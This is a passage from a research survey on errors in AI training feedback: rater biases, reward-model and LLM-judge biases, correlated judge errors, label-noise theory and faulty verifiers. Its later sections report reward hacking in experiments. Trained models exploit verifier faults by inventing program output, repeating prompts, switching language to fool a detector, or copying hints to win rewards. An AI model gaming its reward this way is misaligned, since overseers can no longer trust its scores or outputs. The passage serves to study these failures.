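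Raters' mood and working conditions could also affect their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress, or reading distressing material for long periods, changes which answers raters prefer. They call this rater state bias, and define a rater's state to cover feelings, attention and self-regulation, which would include fatigue. They predict that strained raters will favor answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings and validate them without reservation, and will like answers less if they move quickly to advice.

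This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and the paper contains no new ratings. Researchers and journalists have documented strain among people who moderate online content or label unsafe material, who often see violence and abuse, work at high speed on insecure contracts and have little psychological support. Psychologists have found that people use their current feelings as information when they judge how good something is. We don't yet know whether the people who compare AI answers work under similar conditions, or whether such conditions have changed their labels.

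The rest of the argument is arithmetic. Let f be the share of ratings that people make under strain, and let δ be the amount by which strain changes the probability of preferring a given answer. Then

recorded preference = unstrained preference + f × δ

If 20% of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer of two equally good answers, then the warmer answer wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations. The extra three points are a bias, so they would not average out even if every rater worked independently.

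Shared working conditions would also reduce how much information the ratings provide. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 and the ratings within each group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This would make the average less certain but would not change its bias. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, and 0.1 is again an illustration. A company that records who made each rating, and when, could look for the bias directly by checking whether raters' choices drift as they see more distressing prompts.

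### Answers that the form produces

The questions on a rating form can change what the ratings measure. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, some crowdworkers checked answers against a list of errors and also gave overall scores, while others gave only overall scores. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely because the checklist had drawn their attention to them. This may help if the checklist covers everything the developer cares about, but it could lead raters to neglect anything it leaves out.

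Many forms also make the rater choose between A and B, with no way to reject both. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined such choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They checked each choice against the scores of eight leading reward models. In 26% of the comparisons, at most three of the eight models scored the rater's choice higher than the alternative. This happened in 21% of the helpfulness comparisons and 39% of the harmlessness comparisons.

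Those eight models learned from other preference data and may share its biases, so Yeh and colleagues also had three people review 160 of the comparisons. The reviewers could judge both answers good or both bad, and the explanations they gave for their choices pointed to several different problems.

Some labels were plain mistakes. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that listed gifts including a bed and toys. Such mistakes made up 64% of the cases in which both the reviewers and all eight models contradicted the original label. Many could be random slips, which would tend to average out over a large dataset.

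Pairs of bad answers are a more systematic problem, and they were common in the harmlessness data. Among the comparisons where most reviewers rejected both answers, 39% contained two harmful suggestions and 36% contained two false or irrelevant answers. The form still recorded a winner for these pairs. A comparison only ranks the two answers, so a reward model trained on it does not learn that both should score low.

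When the reviewers disagreed, it was usually because they applied different standards. In 37% of the disagreements they had different thresholds for a good answer, and in 29% they used different criteria. Another 28% were matters of taste, such as travel tips for a user the raters knew nothing about.

### Opinions made up on the spot

A rating form can collect opinions that the rater does not hold, a claim Ghafouri and colleagues base on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people asked the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Researchers call these responses non-attitudes. People have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they react differently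 to a treatment when its 90% survival rate is described as a 10% death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which some annotators scored the same answer more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers studied 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset, because the researchers studied only cases with inconsistent scores. They also depend on the researchers' view of which topics people could have an opinion about.

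Wording affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The percentages come from only three pairs, so they would probably differ for other prompts.

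If people's judgments scatter around the view they would hold after careful thought, the scatter is noise and averages out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But they argue that averaging fails when judgments change with something irrelevant, such as the wording of a prompt or the order of the answers. They also argue that inconsistent raters lean in one direction.

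In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this gap as the shift in the mean rating when researchers remove inconsistent annotators. If both halves gave about the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

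The abstract also states that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, the researchers drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. Some reversals are expected whichever annotators are left out, because small panels often disagree about borderline prompts.

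The measure of inconsistency in this analysis is also open to doubt. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and it does not use repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who carefully separates mild from serious requests about self-harm can therefore count as less consistent than one who rates nearly all of them 90. The lenient group may include many people who have firm opinions and draw finer distinctions. Even if their ratings are unstable, nothing in the data shows that the stricter group is closer to the truth.

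Whatever causes the 13-point gap, the two groups' ratings center on different values, so the average depends on how many of each group a developer happens to recruit. Screening would be difficult because age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which varied more between themes than between people. The researchers reject carelessness as the main explanation, since annotators who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

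## Which errors do AI judges and reward models add?

A reward model learns from raters' judgments, including their errors. It can also add errors from the existing language model that developers adapt to output a score instead of text. The reward model scores millions of answers in the same way, so its errors recur across them, as they would if a single labeler rated everything. An LLM judge has the same weakness, although developers usually use an existing model without further training and give it written instructions on what to look for.

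### What the language model underneath contributes

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, separated the language model's contribution to a reward model's biases from the raters' contribution. They had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answers were so short, they could score every entry in a model's vocabulary and find the highest-scoring ones. In earlier work, two reward models trained by the same developer on the same comparisons had favored different answers. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

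Ten leading reward models followed this pattern. Compared with those built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, which differed only in the underlying language model. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen still remained.

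Neither "love" nor "freedom" is the correct answer, so the difference between the two models is not an error against a known truth. But it cannot come from the raters, because their choices were the same for both models. The experiments used small models and one-word answers, so the effect on full-length answers is less certain.

### Formatting, elaboration, position and tone

Formatting bias is easier to test because researchers can remove the formatting without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) paired answers that used a feature such as bold type with copies that lacked it, making 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased rater would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, chose it in 89.5% of pairs for bold type, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists. The rates for six other preference models varied widely, from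 15% to 97% for emojis.

They also tested how little biased data can cause such a preference. They took a public dataset and removed every comparison that contained lists or bold type. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists in 51% of pairs and bold type in 57.5%. They then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5% for lists and 88% for bold type. Even 0.14%, which is at most about 100 pairs, raised the rate for lists to 71.5%.

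Such a small number of pairs is probably enough to bias a reward model because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, the formatted answer always wins, and the cleaned data contained no pairs that contradicted this pattern. A reward model trained on data with many well-formatted losing answers should be harder to bias. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained language models against the biased reward models, the language models used more lists and bold type.

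AI judges favor longer answers mainly when the added words look substantial. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assembled answers from true and false statements and added empty, authoritative-sounding clauses to some. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with these clauses in every pair with equal content, but it marked down obvious padding.

Xu and colleagues then had fifteen judges compare every pair in sets of 30 answers, in both orders. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for elaboration and position. Comparisons alone cannot separate a preference for elaboration from real differences in quality, but they had assigned elaboration independently of quality. Even so, the elaboration figures are better for comparing judges than for measuring the exact size of each judge's preference. The last column comes from the fitted position term.

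| Judge | Points added by elaboration | Chance of choosing the first-shown of two equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 80% |

Elaboration hardly affected the strongest judges, but position still did. The samples for these judges were small, with three sets of answers for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet and one for Opus. Position bias is the easier of the two to handle. A developer can reduce it by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, but this doesn't reduce the effect of elaboration.

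The evidence on confident tone is less direct. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model, subtracting points for length (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. The researchers conclude that blocking one bias pushed training toward another. This would happen if the reward model scored confident answers higher, but short answers also have less room for hedging, so they may sound more confident regardless of how the reward model scores confidence.

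### Which of these biases do people share?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human preferences with those of three LLM judges and four reward models, all four trained on the same public data. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the reward models and LLM judges rated the same pairs. On average, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

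The reward models matched people most closely on list structure, where they contradicted the majority in only about 15% of pairs, so they seem to have inherited that bias from people. On jargon and vagueness, they contradicted the majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. They chose the version that agreed with the user about as often as people did, but in different cases, so they contradicted people in about 41% of pairs. The LLM judges chose that version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

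The preference for jargon may have started as a slight tilt in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Part of the increase from there comes from the method of measurement, because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which version scored higher, not by how much. In the Bradley–Terry model, 54.4% corresponds to a lead of 0.18 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead would score the jargon version higher every time the two answers were otherwise equal.

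Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Arithmetic does not explain why the two leaned in opposite directions. Jargon may often accompany expertise in ordinary answers, so a reward model can learn to treat it as a sign of quality. Rewriting an answer to add jargon does not add expertise, and people apparently noticed this.

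An AI judge or reward model that agrees with human raters can still misjudge quality, because raters overlook factual errors and like some features for their own sake. For example, a reward model and the raters may both score a list highly when a paragraph would be a better answer.

### Judges that favor models like themselves

Earlier studies found that LLM judges favor their own output, so developers often use a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough to avoid the bias.

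They first needed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option of a multiple-choice question, adds up the products, and averages the sums over all questions. The chance agreement is what two unrelated models would reach if they gave the right answer the same average probability as the real models and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.6. The chance agreement is 0.6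 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.41. If the observed agreement is 0.65, CAPA is about 0.40. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models on open-ended versions of difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar each model was to each judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between grade and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, because better models resemble good judges more. Controlling for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions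 (51% against 41%).

A judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it would give the same wrong answer itself, even if it has no preference for a familiar style. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 right and misses all 20 that the judge misses. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20, the weaker model's grade is 72 instead of 60. A model better than the judge loses points because the judge marks some of its right answers wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and gave stronger models too little credit.

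Similarity also matters when one model labels training data for another, because a labeler that makes different mistakes can correct some of the other model's. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes had been less like the smaller model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

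### Different models, the same mistakes

Using several different judges would solve these problems if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, which measures how similar models' mistakes are, was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is unknown.

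Kim and colleagues found the same trend in a larger collection. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options seem plausible to almost all models and people.

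Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, therefore included people. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labeled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

which gives 2.2 for these nine. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth about 5.8 on the same items. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the reference was the majority opinion. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes.

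AI models also make correlated errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, though that range comes from other studies.

Newer AI judges also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much information as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs, this would mean both are wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.6%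 if their errors were independent.

Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of this correlation, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation in a panel of ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompt styles each. But for judges that are rarely wrong, even a few bad labels could account for a large share of the recorded errors.

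A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judge configurations to check product data for online shops. It estimated that they were worth only 2.6 votes, but together they beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but a developer needs correct answers to know which member that is. Adding weaker models can also help because their errors can differ from those of stronger models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier judges raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 votes and its accuracy from 90% to 91.5%.

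### The case for AI raters

AI raters are cheap. Xu and colleagues put the cost of evaluating 30 answers with a cheap judge at about 1.4 cents, whereas Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 for each pair. The strongest judges cost 10 to 100 times as much, or at most about $1.40 for the 30 answers. AI raters also do not tire or become distressed by what they read, although their verdicts can vary. With a common setting that adds randomness, GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when asked again.

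Researchers can also examine AI raters far more thoroughly than people. A crowdworker couldn't score every word in a vocabulary, or judge 870 ordered pairs from one set of answers without remembering the earlier ones. This is partly why the list of known AI biases is so long and precise. Developers can retrain a reward model once they know its bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues did so using examples in which the jargon-filled or vague version lost, and reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

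The strongest judges are also accurate on some tasks. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked out all five fully correct answers in every set. But on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three newer judges that Hossain and colleagues tested matched the reference label only 71% of the time on average, and a majority vote of the three matched it only 68%. They did much better on the general pairs, perhaps because the right choice on the safety pairs is more open to dispute.

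## When does training average errors out, and when does the model learn them?

Training averages out random errors, but the model learns errors that depend on something in the item or the answer. Whether the errors are random usually matters more than the share of labels or rewards that are wrong. A model can learn the right rule when 20% of the labels are wrong at random, and a wrong rule when only 2% are wrong but the errors follow a pattern.

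### Random and item-dependent label errors

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on emails that people have labeled. For each kind of email, the filter learns what share of the labels say "spam" and predicts the more common label. Let η be the share of such emails that really are spam. Suppose also that labelers slip and record the opposite label with probability ρ, whatever the email contains. Then

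recorded share = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × η

If 90% of emails offering cheap watches are spam and each label has a 20% chance (ρ) of being flipped, then 74% of those emails will be labeled spam. As long as ρ is below 50%, most emails of a given kind are labeled spam exactly when most of them are spam, so the best prediction for every email stays the same. The computer scientists Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced this model of random flips in 1988.

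The flips do slow learning. In the example, the distance from 50% shrinks from 40 points to 24, a factor of 0.6. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this factor the relative signal strength in *Label Noise*. In their bounds, the error from limited data grows in proportion to 1/0.6, so the company would need about 2.8 times as many labels to offset it.

Labelers may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose they overlook 40% of spam but never mistake a genuine email for spam. An email with a 70% chance of being spam then has only a 42% chance of being labeled spam, so a filter trained on these labels lets it through. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) that unequal error rates only move the cutoff for blocking an email, in this case from a 50% to an 83% chance of being spam. Emails more likely to be spam are still more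 likely to be labeled spam, and a developer who knows the two error rates can restore the right cutoff by weighting the filter's two kinds of mistake differently.

Errors that depend on the item can do more harm than random ones. Suppose 3% of all email is fraud that copies a bank's design, and labelers mark 70% of it as genuine. Only about 2% of all labels are wrong, a tenth as many as when 20% are flipped at random. But most of the fake bank emails are labeled genuine, so the filter that fits the labels best lets all of them through. The crowdworkers who overlooked most factual errors in assertive answers made this kind of mistake.

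Zhu and colleagues proved that if the recorded majority is wrong for a share ε of items, no method that sees only the recorded labels can guarantee an extra error below ε/2 in a two-class task, however many labels it has. In the email example, that is 1.5%. They also proved that training on the labels as if they were correct guarantees an extra error of at most ε, or 3% in the example, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Elaborate methods for handling noise therefore can't improve much on this guarantee unless they use other information. Im and Grigas (2023) had similarly concluded, in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, that learning requires some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

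Errors that depend on the item can also be harmless. If labelers make more mistakes on blurred photographs than on sharp ones but are right more often than not about each photograph, the best classifier does not change, provided the true label is never in doubt. When the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, the errors also don't change which classifier has the lowest average of the two classes' error rates. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) found that this is not generally true when the chance varies from item to item.

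### How random verifier errors slow learning

A common way to train a model against a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO compares them:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

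Suppose the verifier accepts a share FP of wrong answers and rejects a share FN of right ones, choosing both at random. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever reward the two have in common, so learning depends on the difference:

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

If both error rates are 20%, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, the same factor as in the spam example. Statisticians call this factor, J, Youden's index.

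Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect of the errors depend on how often the model is right. If the model gets half of its answers right, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without the errors, and the signal falls to 60% of its clean value. If it gets only 10% right, the errors also raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.44, and the signal falls to 41%.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the outcome of such training depends on J. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer, and random errors only slow the training, which takes roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5. If J is zero the model drifts, and if J is negative wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

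Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so a model that learns more slowly can still end up worse. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a small model with errors added to its verifier. Rejecting 10% of right answers lowered the model's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, and accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8, although J is 0.9 in both cases. The standard deviation may explain part of the difference, because on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, these false positives weaken the signal by 31% and the false negatives by only 6%.

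*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that some models tolerate a lot of random error. One Qwen model rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4. Many developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, training then settles at a level that depends on J, so more steps may not close the gap with training on correct rewards.

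One well-known result does not fit the theory. Completely random rewards, for which J is zero, raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on the same test by 21 points. Other model families gained little or got worse. The test questions may have been in the Qwen model's earlier training data, or a feature of the training algorithm may have strengthened behavior the model already had. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

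### Errors that follow a pattern

J depends on how many errors a verifier makes, not on which answers they affect. But real verifiers tend to repeat their errors, as when a checker that compares text rejects every "1/2" because the answer key says "0.5". *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers that different checkers caught. Public code tests caught 82–91%, checks on logic puzzles 35–56%, and a language model checking mathematics answers only 9–13%. The language model rejected few right answers, so its J was about 0.1. If its errors were random, a model trained on its verdicts would improve, but slowly.

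*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the errors are not random. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one fault at a time to the verifier and still track the models' true accuracy. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with each fault. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved in a single attempt.

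| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct verifier | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that set formulas on separate lines | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
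| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

Systematic false negatives also delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers with formulas on separate lines, the models stopped writing them that way and then learned almost normally. The models learned even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. But if the verifier rejects all answers on a subject, the model can't avoid the error and gets no useful signal about that subject.

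Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models soon produced so many of them that by about step 50 the verifier accepted almost every answer. If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Accuracy then plateaued. Qwen's plateau of 64–69% is a smaller improvement than the table suggests, because the untrained model already solved 53% of the problems when the researchers reduced the randomness in its answers.

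### Why one word stalled learning and another caused a collapse

Answers containing "Certainly" or "python" earned the full reward on any question. With "Certainly", the model wrote the word first and then did the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up its output. It gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. Early in training, only about a fifth of ordinary calculations earned a reward, while every answer with the word "python" did, so the model learned to invent output instead of calculating.

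To predict which triggers would do this, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger, computed with the correct verifier. It is positive if those answers tend to be right more often than the others. They then trained OLMo with around 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one at a time. Four examples show the pattern.

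| Trigger | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases belong to normal working, so using them more often did not harm the calculations, but accuracy stopped improving once every answer earned a reward. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was rarer, and it disappeared during training. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to the influence of correct answers, which rarely contained the phrase. Their explanation is reasonable, but they do not derive it. Any answer containing the phrase still earns the full reward,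 so a rare trigger could spread in other circumstances.

The error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the outcome. The models collapsed with the "python" verifier, even though it began with few false positives and therefore a high J. They learned with the verifier that rejected all English answers, which began with a J near zero. In another test, the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only those above the right number or only those below it. This lowered the initial error rate but made the final accuracy worse, especially for OLMo. Accepting near misses on both sides keeps the model's guesses centered roughly on the right number, while a one-sided range probably makes them consistently too high or too low.

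The outcome also depended on the model and on how consistently the undeserved reward was given. A third model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python", so that fault did not affect it. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the two main models did not exploit it and learned almost normally.

Using the correct verifier at every tenth step made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct calculation.

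These results held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they come from one simple task with artificial faults. A real verifier may have several faults at once, and they can interact. When the researchers combined the "Certainly" fault with the rejection of English and gave the rejection priority, Qwen answered in Chinese and avoided both faults, while OLMo collapsed.

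Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide some of the missing theory. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, and they let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In an idealized version of training, q grows exactly when

leakage + q × D² > 0

Here D measures how much the parameter changes that favor accepted errors differ from those that favor right answers. Leakage is positive if changes that favor right answers over rejected answers favor accepted errors even more. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so an increase in accepted errors can cause a further increase. In a simulation, accuracy rose along with the reward when q began at 10%, rose and then fell when q began at 30%, and fell throughout when q began at 50%.

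Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. Before training with the verifier, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept and 40% wrong answers that it would reject. If the model's own answers initially had the same mixture, the verifier accepted 30 of every 70 wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.57. Random errors at that rate would only have slowed learning. Instead, after 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, though only 2.2% were correct. The result is extreme because the researchers made copying the hint much easier than doing the task.

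### A test suite already in use

The faults in these experiments were deliberate, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied faults already present in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems that developers use for training. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred. Among programs from an untrained model that passed the original tests, about 15% failed the extra ones.

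Zhang trained two versions of the same small Qwen model on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main comparison and its threshold in advance. Zhang repeated the experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models.

The original tests inflated the Qwen model's training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, the version trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower than the other version. The statistical upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a negligible loss. Throughout training, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests.

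Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs and classed 48% as faulty, with an uncertainty range of 36–60%. Most of the others had failed because the extra tests were defective, used invalid inputs or required a convention that the problem did not specify. The faulty programs did not look like tricks, and all 55 from the problem that produced the most were different. The untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing errors and did not teach new ones.

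Like Egashira and colleagues, Zhang found that the training reward overstated what the models could do, and that most of the rewarded errors were ones the models already made before training. Zhang could predict on which problems faulty programs would earn rewards by testing 16 samples per problem in advance (rank correlation 0.80). But Egashira and colleagues saw accepted errors spread until accuracy stalled or collapsed, and Zhang saw neither.

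The most likely reason for the difference is that a trigger word such as "python" raises the reward on every question, while a gap in one problem's tests rewards a particular mistake, such as mishandling empty lists, on that problem only. The faulty programs did have some influence. In 12–14% of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. But this did not teach the model a single habit that it could use on every problem.

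Zhang's experiment also had less learning to disrupt. Training improved the Qwen models by only 2–3 points on new problems, whereas training with the correct verifier in the arithmetic experiment added 65–77 points. A loss of 0.75 points would therefore be a sizable part of the Qwen gain. Larger models or longer programs might give different results. Zhang tested a longer run of 800 steps and again found no growth in suspect rewards, although the evidence was strong only for the DeepSeek model. On new problems with weak original tests, the Qwen model trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other version, which hints at local damage, but for DeepSeek the difference went the other way.

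Rad and colleagues' theory fits part of this. The original tests reject most wrong programs, so J is well above zero. Under the theory, accepted errors should therefore not take over and should become rarer, but their share of the rewards fell only in the DeepSeek model.

### Natural errors that do spread

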